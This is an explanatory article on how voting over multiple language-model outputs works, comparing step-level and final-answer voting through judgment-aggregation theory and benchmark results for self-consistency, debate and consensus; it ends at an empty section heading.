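# Voting on each step or on the final answer in multi-agent language-model reasoning

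## What is voted on, and when do the two schemes disagree?

Voting in multi-agent language-model reasoning combines the outputs of several language-model calls, so that a mistake in one call need not make the result wrong. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs because it draws each word or word fragment from a probability distribution. Engineers use this variation by running one model many times, or several models, and counting votes. In *final-answer voting*, each run works through the whole problem, and the most frequent final answer wins. In *step-level voting*, the runs vote on one piece of the work at a time, such as a line of a calculation or a move in a puzzle. The two schemes often return the same result, but they can also return opposite results from identical votes. Legal scholars described this discrepancy well before language models existed.

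### Agents, steps and majorities

An *agent* is one language-model call or process that casts a vote. Several agents may be samples from the same model. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), for example, uses one model with different personas as its debating agents. A *step* is the smallest unit that a system puts to a vote, such as a line of reasoning, a premise or a single action. A *chain* is the full sequence of steps that leads to a final answer or a finished task.

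The word "majority" refers to two different rules. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) says that an option has a majority if more than n/2 of the n voters support it, and a plurality if it has more supporters than any other option. If four of ten agents answer 18 and the other six each give a different number, 18 has a plurality but not a majority.

Much of the machine-learning literature says "majority" and means plurality. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known form of final-answer voting. They prompt a model with worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning, and then sample m outputs at random. Each output i consists of a reasoning path rᵢ and an answer aᵢ. The method ignores the paths and returns

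argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if output i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the formula asks only for the largest count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the name and adds that the rule can work even if only 30% of chains are correct, provided the wrong answers scatter. Other ballots are possible. The debating agents in *Decision Protocols* can also rank the final answers, distribute up to 25 points among them, or list every answer they approve of. All of these are still votes on finished answers.

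### One problem, counted both ways

Suppose a shop buys four boxes of twelve pens, gives six pens away and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much money does it take in? A direct solution has three steps: 4 × 12 = 48 pens, 48 − 6 = 42 pens, and 42 × 2 = 84 dollars.

Suppose agents A and B solve the problem correctly, while agent C writes 48 − 6 = 44 and finishes with 88 dollars. Final-answer voting returns 84 by two votes to one. Step-level voting returns 48 unanimously, then 42 by two votes to one, then 84. The schemes agree here and differ only in whether the vote removes C's error at the second step or at the end.

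However, there are two kinds of step-level voting, and they behave differently. In the *tallying* kind, every agent finishes its own chain, and a program then lines up the chains and takes the most frequent entry at each position. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a similar method that also starts from finished chains. It merges the parts where agents reason alike and examines the points where they diverge, but it settles those points by auditing the reasoning instead of counting votes.

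In the *fixing* kind, the agents vote on one step, the program fixes the winner, and everyone continues from it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MAKER, and applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. At each step the program sends the current state of the puzzle to a series of separate model calls, each of which returns a move and the resulting state. The program discards responses that show warning signs and counts identical ones until one leads every other by k votes, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. It then adds the winning move to the solution and passes the winning state to the next group of calls. Each agent sees only what its one step requires, so no agent has a complete chain of its own.

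### Errors at different steps

Now suppose each of the three agents makes one mistake on the pen problem, each at a different step. A writes 4 × 12 = 46, B writes 48 − 6 = 44, and C writes 42 × 2 = 82. The table shows the numbers they produce when each works alone and when they settle each step by vote before continuing.

| | Working alone | With each winner fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 46, 40, **80** | 46, 42, 84 |
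| Agent B | 48, 44, **88** | 48, 44, 84 |
| Agent C | 48, 42, **82** | 48, 42, 82 |
| Outcome | three-way tie, all wrong | 48, 42, **84** |

No agent here reaches the right final answer, so no method of voting on final answers can select it. When the agents vote on each fixed step, the right result wins every vote two to one. The agents make the same mistakes in both columns, and the step votes only keep each mistake from carrying into later steps.

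Tallying the finished chains does not help the group in this example. The second entries are 40, 44 and 42. Agent A subtracted six correctly, but from the wrong number, so its vote no longer matches C's. One could credit A with a valid subtraction, but that requires judging whether the step is correct, which is what a *step verifier*, a model that assesses single steps, does.

Tallying works when the steps are independent. If the problem had asked for three separate prices on a bill and then their sum, an error in one price would leave the other two intact, and the tally would recover all three. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes how people's votes on each step can also conflict with their votes on the conclusion. Three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the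 danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three reject the sacrifice even though each condition passes by two votes to one.

The gap between the two schemes widens as the reasoning chain gets longer. If ten agents work through ten independent steps and each makes one mistake, at a different step, then every step gets nine correct votes out of ten, but no agent has a fully correct chain. This is only a counting example, not evidence of how often real agents' errors are spread this evenly.

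### Different routes to the same answer

In the opposite case, all three agents are right but use different methods. A starts by calculating that there are 48 pens, as before. B starts with the 24 dollars that a box brings in, multiplies by four to get 96, and subtracts 12 dollars for the pens given away. C notices that six pens are half a box, which leaves 3.5 boxes at 24 dollars each. All three get 84 dollars, so final-answer voting is unanimous, but their first steps are 48, 24 and 3.5, with one vote each.

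Self-consistency relies on this pattern. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a complex problem usually has one correct answer that can be reached in several ways. They conjecture that correct chains of reasoning agree on the final answer more often than faulty chains do. If so, counting only final answers improves the vote, because it pools agents that reach the same answer through very different steps.

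Voting requires answers that can be compared. Wang and colleagues extract whatever follows "The answer is" and limit the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) notes that a majority vote is undefined for free-form text. It describes Universal Self-Consistency, a variant that replaces the vote with a language model's judgment of how consistent the outputs are. Intermediate steps tend to be closer to free-form text than final answers are, so step-level voting is more likely to have this problem.

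MAKER counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a classifier, perhaps another language model, could group outputs that mean the same thing. This would combine votes for "48" and "forty-eight pens", but not votes for 48 and 24, which are first steps of two different correct solutions.

A split vote can also let a wrong step win. If two more agents both write 4 × 12 = 46, then 46 wins the first step with two votes out of five, because the three agents who began correctly split their votes. Final-answer voting over the same five agents returns 84, with three votes against two for 80.

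Tallying has an extra problem here, since the most frequent entries at successive positions may come from different routes and may not form a chain when combined. Pacuit (2012), in *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, presents an abstract version of this problem, due to Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in which 13 voters decide three yes-or-no proposals. Each proposal fails by seven votes to six, so the group rejects all three, a combination that no voter chose.

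### The doctrinal paradox

The two schemes can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake or chooses another route, as somebody always did in the pen problem. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, studied appeal courts whose judges must settle more than one issue in a case. In their standard example, three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

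| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly to his or her own findings. If the court counts verdicts, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts votes on each issue and then applies the law, it finds both a contract and a breach, each by two to one, so the defendant loses. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. Kornhauser and Sager's version of the table in *The Many as One* (2004) gives the court's view of liability as "Y / N".

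List and Pettit attribute the disagreement to which people make up each majority. Judges 1 and 2 find a contract, and judges 1 and 3 find a breach. Only judge 1 belongs to both majorities, so only that judge holds the defendant liable. In the company example, no employee belonged to all three majorities.

The study of such cases grew into a field called judgment aggregation, which asks how a group can form consistent views on logically connected questions. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) uses the standard names for the two ways of counting. A *conclusion-based procedure* takes a vote on the conclusion alone, while a *premise-based procedure* takes a vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. Final-answer voting is the conclusion-based procedure. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) notes that this procedure leaves the group with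 no view on the premises, and self-consistency likewise returns an answer with no agreed reasoning for it. Step-level voting is the premise-based procedure, with two qualifications. Judges can only say yes or no to each premise, whereas agents can propose any number of different steps. The last step of a chain also usually goes to a vote of its own rather than being derived from the earlier ones, though little may be left to decide once the group has fixed those.

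The paradox shows that the two procedures can disagree, but not which one is right, and either could be right for the same table of votes. If there was a contract and a breach, the issue-by-issue count gives the correct verdict. If there was a contract but no breach, the count of verdicts is correct, although judge 3 reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always superior. They recommend that judges take a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing such things as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and whether the issues are independent. Arithmetic problems have a correct answer, so for language models one can also ask which procedure finds it more often. That depends on error rates, which the table does not give.

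### Why a cleverer count does not help

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the conflict under fairly mild demands. Suppose the group must judge two separate propositions and their conjunction. Its rule should accept any combination of individually consistent views, give every voter equal weight, and treat every proposition in the same way. No such rule can always give the group a view on every proposition while keeping those views consistent and including whatever follows from them. The premise-based procedure avoids this result by treating premises and conclusions differently, and the conclusion-based procedure does so by leaving the group without a view on the premises.

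Tolerating a few inconsistent outcomes does not allow many more voting rules. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, considers rules that are almost always consistent and decide each issue almost independently of the others. When a conclusion requires two premises together and the tolerances are small enough, such a rule must either almost always reject one of the premises or come close to requiring unanimous consent from some fixed set of voters.

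Requiring a large enough majority keeps the group's views consistent, but the majority needed grows with the number of propositions. List and Pettit report that with k propositions, consistency is guaranteed if each view needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. That is more than two thirds for three propositions and more than 99% for a hundred. The group will also often have no view on a proposition, because neither it nor its negation reaches the threshold.

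In this literature, the counterpart to the fixing kind of step-level voting is the *sequential priority rule*, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Under such a rule, a group takes propositions in a set order, and earlier decisions constrain later ones. The results are consistent, but they can depend on the order. If the court decides on contract, then breach, then liability, it finds the defendant liable. If it starts with liability, it decides "not liable" by two to one, then finds a contract by two to one, and then has to deny the breach, although two of the three judges believe there was one. List's *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* proves that, under some conditions, groups cannot avoid this dependence on order. The dependence also leaves groups open to manipulation by whoever sets the agenda.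 In the pen problem, the arithmetic mostly determines the order, since nobody can subtract from 48 before computing it. On tasks that can start in several places, the first winning step also determines which questions the agents face next.

### What the paradox needs

The paradox depends on the last column of the judges' table, which records the three judges' verdicts. List and Pettit assume that each person's views are consistent and complete, meaning that everyone accepts or rejects every proposition. They concede that people will not often meet this standard. Language models need not meet it either, since a model can write a final answer that does not follow from its own steps. Agents that finish their own chains do at least supply an entry for every column, so the paradox can appear openly in the tallying kind of step-level voting, and a program could detect it by comparing the votes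 on the steps with the votes on the final answer.

The fixing kind produces no such record. Suppose the three judges had worked this way. They vote on whether there was a contract, judge 3 is outvoted, and the court tells all three to assume that a contract exists. They then vote on the breach, and judge 2 is outvoted. When they are finally asked whether a defendant who breached a valid contract is liable, all three say yes. The two-to-one majority against liability never appears in any count, because by then no judge is reasoning from their own findings. In MAKER, different calls handle different steps, so no agent even has earlier findings to set aside. To learn whether final-answer voting would have given a different result, an engineer would have to run the task again and let each agent finish its own chain.

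## How much does a vote on final answers help, with and without debate?

Voting on final answers raises accuracy when the model's most common answer is correct, and lowers it when a wrong answer is more common. Measured gains range from nearly 18 percentage points, for a 2022 model on school mathematics, to about one point, for a recent model that already answers most questions correctly. Some systems add multi-agent debate, in which the agents read each other's answers and revise their own before voting. Voting alone usually does about as well as debate followed by a vote, with exceptions that depend on the model and the task.

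### Why a vote can work when most chains are wrong

Self-consistency, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs a *temperature* above zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, and at zero the chains would be nearly identical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range. It also reports the method's best-known result, in which Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

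Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, describe the vote as an estimate of the model's answer distribution, meaning the probability that it gives each possible answer to a question. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote becomes more likely to pick the model's most probable answer. Li and colleagues checked this by finding the most probable answer from a very large sample and counting how often smaller votes picked it. As the number of votes grew, the match rate climbed towards 100% and accuracy rose too. Voting therefore removes the randomness of relying on a single sample, but it cannot change which answer the model is most likely to give.

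This is why a vote can succeed when most chains are wrong. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each, forty samples will contain about 12 votes for the correct answer and about 4 for each wrong one, so the correct answer nearly always wins. If the model is still right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with its other errors scattered, that wrong answer gets about 16 votes to the correct answer's 12 and usually wins.

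Temperature changes the distribution of answers being voted on. Li and colleagues found that a higher temperature makes single chains less accurate but raises the accuracy that the vote settles at as samples are added, and that the best temperature is often near 1.0. With few samples, a lower temperature does better, because it takes more votes to rank answers whose probabilities are close. They therefore propose lowering the temperature during sampling when the top two answers are close and raising it when one is well ahead. With 40 samples on competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 36.5% to 38.7%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. At the best starting temperature, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the method mostly helps engineers who don't already know a good setting.

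### When more votes lower accuracy

The effect is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible answers. If each of k agents is right with probability p, independently of the others, and k is odd, the majority is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j agents are right. With p = 0.6, three votes give 64.8% and nine give 73.3%. With p = 0.4, three votes give 35.2% and nine give 26.7%.

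*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows that voting can lower accuracy when a model is usually wrong. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the work of coding agents met yes-or-no criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, a single call was wrong more often than right. Accuracy on these was 10.5% with one vote, 6.5% with three, 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The result with nine votes had to be zero because the researchers used the same nine runs to identify the criteria that the model usually got wrong.

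Most test sets contain both questions that voting helps and questions that it hurts. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that overall accuracy on such a mixture can rise with the number of votes and later fall. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One vote gives an average accuracy of 65.0%, three give 66.2%, five give 65.4% and seven give 64.4%. Accuracy on the easy half rises mostly with the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard half keeps falling, so the average approaches 50% as more votes are added. With other mixtures, accuracy can fall first and rise later. The claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that accuracy improves steadily with more chains is therefore not true in general.

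*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions. Voting over 64 chains gave lower expected accuracy than a single chain on more than half of the questions. Average accuracy need not fall, though, because voting can gain more on one question than it loses on another. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and a wrong answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If it answers another correctly 40% of the time and no wrong answer is as common, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

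*When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two low-compute signals for choosing which questions to vote on, the agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each next word. Neither identified the questions where voting helps. High agreement can mean that the model reliably solves a question or that it reliably makes the same mistake.

The average gain from voting over many questions is easier to predict if a sample of them has known answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two calls per question are enough to put limits on this gain. Suppose single calls are right 60% of the time. If both calls are right on 60% of the questions, the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, so voting adds nothing. If both are right on only 36%, or 0.6 × 0.6, the model has the same 60% chance on every question,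 and a large vote would bring accuracy close to 100%. A model that is less accurate on one call can therefore be more accurate after a vote. For example, a model that always solves 65% of questions and never solves the rest stays at 65%, while one with a 60% chance on every question reaches 73% with nine votes. The paper reports one such reversal.

### The margin between the two likeliest answers

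Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a lower bound on the success of a vote when there are more than two possible answers. Let N be the number of agents, K the number of possible answers, and Δ the *margin*, which is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the likeliest wrong one. If the agents answer independently, the correct answer is the likeliest, and N is greater than K/Δ², then

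P(the correct answer wins) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The bound depends on the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, not on the correct answer's probability alone. An answer with a 30% chance whose closest rival has 10% gets the same guarantee as one with 55% whose closest rival has 35%. Halving the lead quadruples the number of agents needed for the same guarantee.

The bound is very conservative. Suppose a question has four options, and each agent picks the right one with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 20%. The bound then applies only above 100 agents, and it guarantees a 95% chance of a correct vote only with at least 746. A normal approximation puts that chance above 98% with just 100 agents. With five agents and four options, the bound requires a margin of about 0.9, so it covers only questions that a single agent would almost always get right anyway.

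Choi and colleagues also give a bound for any number of agents N, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), which requires each agent to be right with probability p above one half. For five agents with p = 0.7, it guarantees only a 33% chance that the vote is right, while the exact value is 83.7%. Both bounds are more useful for showing what a vote's accuracy depends on than for predicting the accuracy of a small vote. If a wrong answer leads by the same margin, the same formula guarantees the same minimum chance that the vote will choose it. Both bounds assume independent agents, but agents built on the same model often share mistakes.

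### Five agents, with and without debate

In debate-then-vote, each agent first answers alone. Then, for a set number of rounds, it reads other agents' responses and writes a new one. The system takes a vote after the last round. Earlier studies compared this procedure mainly with a single agent, so its gains could have come from the debate or from voting on several answers. Choi and colleagues separated the two by also taking a vote on the first answers, before any debate.

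They ran five agents on the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, GSM8K, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA), and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts (HH-RLHF). They tested three kinds of debate, each with 2, 3 and 5 rounds. In decentralized debate, every agent reads every other agent's response. In sparse debate, each agent reads only some of them, and in centralized debate, one agent collects the responses and writes the update. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with debate results from the version that had the best average for each model, which was two rounds of decentralized debate for Qwen and two rounds of sparse debate for Llama.

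| | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, one agent | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | **99.0** | 76.0 | 73.2 | **89.0** | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | **94.0** | 88.7 | 73.9 | **87.3** | 81.3 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | **80.5** | 74.4 | **82.0** | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 54.0 | **55.6** | 37.9 | **51.6** | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | **80.3** | **80.3** | 62.7 | **69.3** | 67.7 |
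| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | **85.7** | 67.7 | **78.0** | 75.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | **49.7** | 44.4 | 49.7 | **52.7** |
| Average | 72.1 | **76.9** | 73.8 | 62.0 | **72.4** | 69.9 |

Voting has the higher average for both models. It also needs only the first five calls, while two rounds of debate among five agents take 15. For Qwen, however, debate beat voting on four of the seven benchmarks and tied on one. Voting's lead for Qwen comes from the two mathematical tasks, especially arithmetic. Without the arithmetic set, debate is ahead by 73.4% to 73.2%. For Llama, voting leads by more than two points even without arithmetic.

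Debate's four wins with Qwen are small, between two and eight questions each on test sets of 126 to 300. The HH-RLHF results are close to the 50% that guessing would give. Some other versions of debate did better on single benchmarks. Llama reached 54.0% on HH-RLHF with five rounds of sparse debate, for example, but choosing the best of nine versions after seeing the results favours debate. Longer debates generally did not help. The Qwen agents' average in decentralized debate fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. With both models, centralized debate averaged less than a single agent.

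Choi and colleagues got similar results in smaller tests with stronger models. With three GPT-4 agents, voting scored slightly higher on arithmetic and HH-RLHF, one round of debate scored higher on CommonsenseQA (87.9% against 87.2%), and the two tied on HellaSwag. When they gave Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, also with different roles, voting still did better, scoring 93.7% against 89.0% for the best debate.

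Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answers. On GSM8K, with the extraction rules of an earlier debate study, two rounds of debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues instead told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. The earlier rules had marked some correct answers as wrong, so part of debate's advantage in earlier work may have come from formatting.

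### Why debate may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents learn from each other only by counting answers. Each agent has some amount of belief in each possible answer, and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one unit of belief in an answer for every response that gave it, including its own.

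Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with three units of belief in the right one and two in the wrong one. Each agent is therefore right with probability 3/5, and on average three of the five first answers are correct. Each agent then reads all five answers and adds one unit of belief for each, which on average means three units for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Its expected belief in the right answer stays at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6. That belief rises to 0.8 if every first answer is right and falls to 0.3 if every one is wrong, but across all possible first rounds the changes average out to zero.

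The general proof is the same calculation. Let S be an agent's total belief, p the share on the correct answer, and n the number of responses it reads. If the authors of those responses are right with an average probability of p, the agent expects to read n·p correct ones, so its expected new share is

(S·p + n·p)/(S + n) = p.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose responses it reads. This holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a ring, as in the sparse debates. Choi and colleagues conjecture that short sparse debates stay close to a martingale.

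The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual agents, so debate can still change the accuracy of the vote. In the example, a vote before the debate is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have added the same first-round answers to their beliefs. Averaged over all possible first rounds, the second vote is right 66.7% of the time. Debate in this model makes the final vote slightly worse because the agents' answers are no longer independent. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also notes that debate can change the correlation between agents without raising their expected accuracy.

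The evidence that debate is a martingale, meaning that it leaves agents' expected accuracy unchanged, is mixed. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy over five rounds as "essentially flat", and Qwen's did change by only about a point or less on four of the seven benchmarks. But between the first round and the fifth, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, where the same model scored 81.4% alone. A martingale would not produce falls this large and consistent, so debate seems to have hurt Qwen on these tasks.

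The researchers tested the theorem more directly by starting from the agents' state after a given round and running the next round five times. They did this only for sparse debate on formal logic, where average accuracy changed by 0.5 to 2.3 points, close to what the theorem predicts.

### Agents that weigh reasons

The theorem assumes that a response affects its readers only through its final answer, so a clear proof and an unsupported guess count equally if they end in the same number. Real agents in these debates read each other's full responses. They could check the reasoning and give more weight to the better argument, but whether they do depends on the model.

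*When Debate Helps* (2026) ran the same debate with two small models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained little over voting, as the theorem predicts, but the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained more, and the gain persisted across rounds. The gain tended to be larger where agents had proposed correct answers that the first vote failed to select. If no agent has proposed the right answer, debate can help only if the agents find it during the discussion.

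*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) changes the model by adding a "private critique", an agent's own assessment of what it has read, to the count of answers. If the critique favours the correct answer on average, expected belief in that answer rises. The paper trains agents for debate to produce this effect.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets agents give more weight to confident peers. If the three correct answers in the earlier example each count as 1.2 units and the two wrong ones as 0.8 each, an agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 6.6/10.2, or about 0.65. This works only if confidence tracks correctness, and agents that are more confident when wrong would lower the belief. The paper also makes the first answers more diverse, which raises the belief at the start of the debate, though the belief is still a martingale from there.

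Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes this result as only seemingly opposed to the martingale theorem. Hu and colleagues treat peers' responses as evidence about hidden concepts that determine the answer, so a response can carry more information than one vote.

Choi and colleagues also tested two ways to break the martingale. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. The two changes improved debate by making it more like a vote. With two rounds of decentralized debate among Qwen agents, they raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, but the simple vote without debate scored 76.9%.

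A third version locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance. After five rounds, the average reached 82.9%. That figure overstates what better judgment could achieve, because under this rule an agent can score well by guessing repeatedly until it is right.

### Voting compared with consensus

A debate can also end without a separate vote if enough agents accept the same proposal. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared four voting rules with three *consensus* rules, which require more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, remarks that it is sometimes unclear whether papers mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting".

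Kaesberg and colleagues used three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert personas. They report that voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on three reasoning datasets, while consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on three knowledge datasets. Almost all of voting's lead came from two datasets, MuSR, a set of murder mysteries (26.4 points), and the reading test SQuAD 2.0 (13.1 points). On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, voting led by 0.2 points.

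*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, which appeared online in July 2026, is Kaesberg's master's thesis from December 2024. It reports the same results for the 8B model, so it is not an independent confirmation. It adds an explanation for the largest gap, which is that both the single agent and the consensus groups had trouble following the instructions on MuSR. It also gives results for Llama 3 70B, which did not have this problem. The table shows the average score for voting minus the average score for consensus, in points.

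| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| Hard mathematics | −1.3 | −11.2 |

The advice to vote on reasoning tasks and seek consensus on knowledge tasks has weak support. Voting's average lead on the three original reasoning tasks shrinks from 13.2 points with the 8B model to 4.4 with the 70B model, and consensus's lead on knowledge tasks shrinks from 2.8 to 0.7. Only the SQuAD result stays large, and it depends on how many of the questions can be answered from the text. With the 8B model, voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones. On hard mathematics, the 70B voting groups scored 12.0% and the consensus groups 23.2%, both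 below the 26.7% scored by a single agent.

The voting and consensus groups also differed in how long they discussed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. Agents in the voting groups had to discuss for three rounds before they could vote, and they took 3.38 rounds on average, while the consensus groups took 1.42. Longer discussion may itself lower accuracy. On StrategyQA, Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall slightly as they increased the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten, and to rise slightly as they added agents, though both trends are noisy. In another experiment, having every agent draft an answer before reading anyone else's improved performance by up to 3.3%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which agents lose some of the benefit of voting once they have read the same answers. Reading each other's work also lets a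 single faulty agent mislead the others.

### What the extra votes cost

A vote over nine agents takes about nine times as much computation as one answer, but the last few votes often cannot change the result. In *EMS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) stop the vote as soon as the outcome is certain. If t of N agents have voted, voting stops when the leading answer has more votes than the runner-up would have if all N − t remaining agents chose it. With nine agents, voting can stop at five to none or five to one, but it must continue at four to one because the runner-up could still win five to four.

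The rule never changes the winner of the full vote, so the savings depend on how quickly the agents agree. EMS first calls the agents that have most often agreed with the group on similar questions. In a test with nine different models on five benchmarks, it called 5.84 agents on average, close to the minimum of five. It used 4,123 tokens per question, compared with 7,381 for the full vote, with the same average accuracy of 87.01%. Past agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since an agent that often shares the group's mistakes also ranks high.

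The same test shows that voting can add little for strong models. The best single model scored 84.8% with 468 tokens per question. A vote over nine samples from that model scored 85.8% with 4,357 tokens, and debate among the three best models scored 86.2% with 8,499. The full vote among nine different models scored 2.2 points higher than the best single model but used nearly sixteen times as many tokens.

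One agent might do as well as several if it could use these extra tokens to think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which they varied from 100 to 10,000. The questions required combining several facts, and the models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap nearly closed, to 42.6% and 42.0%. With 100, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela note that this is too few tokens for useful reasoning in either design.

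Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Agents produce their messages from the original context, so the messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than that context, and may contain less. A single agent that uses its whole context perfectly therefore cannot do worse than one that sees only the messages. Real models, however, do not use their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, a group of agents that worked through the problem in sequence did better than the single agent.

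This study does not settle whether final-answer voting helps. In one of its designs, several agents answered independently, but a judge rather than a vote chose the final answer. That design averaged 33.3% at 1,000 tokens and 42.0% at 10,000. The information-theoretic argument also applies less directly to self-consistency, where each agent sees the full question and passes on only its answer. In addition, the token limits were only maximums, and the single agent generally used fewer tokens than the groups. A fair test of self-consistency would compare one long chain with a vote over several shorter chains that use the same number of tokens in total.

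### Voting with reasoning models

Many recent models are trained to reason at length before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that going from one sample to eight helped models without such reasoning about three times as much as models with it.

This difference has two causes. When reasoning models are wrong, they tend to repeat the same wrong answer, which leaves less disagreement for a vote to exploit. They are also wrong less often, which made the group of questions where this matters 2.7 times smaller. A small gain from voting can therefore reflect a model's existing accuracy as well as errors that are harder to outvote.

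The same paper tested whether giving confident answers more weight improves a vote. It compared seven weighting methods with a plain count, using eight models and five benchmarks. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat the plain count.

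## When does voting on each step beat voting on the whole chain?

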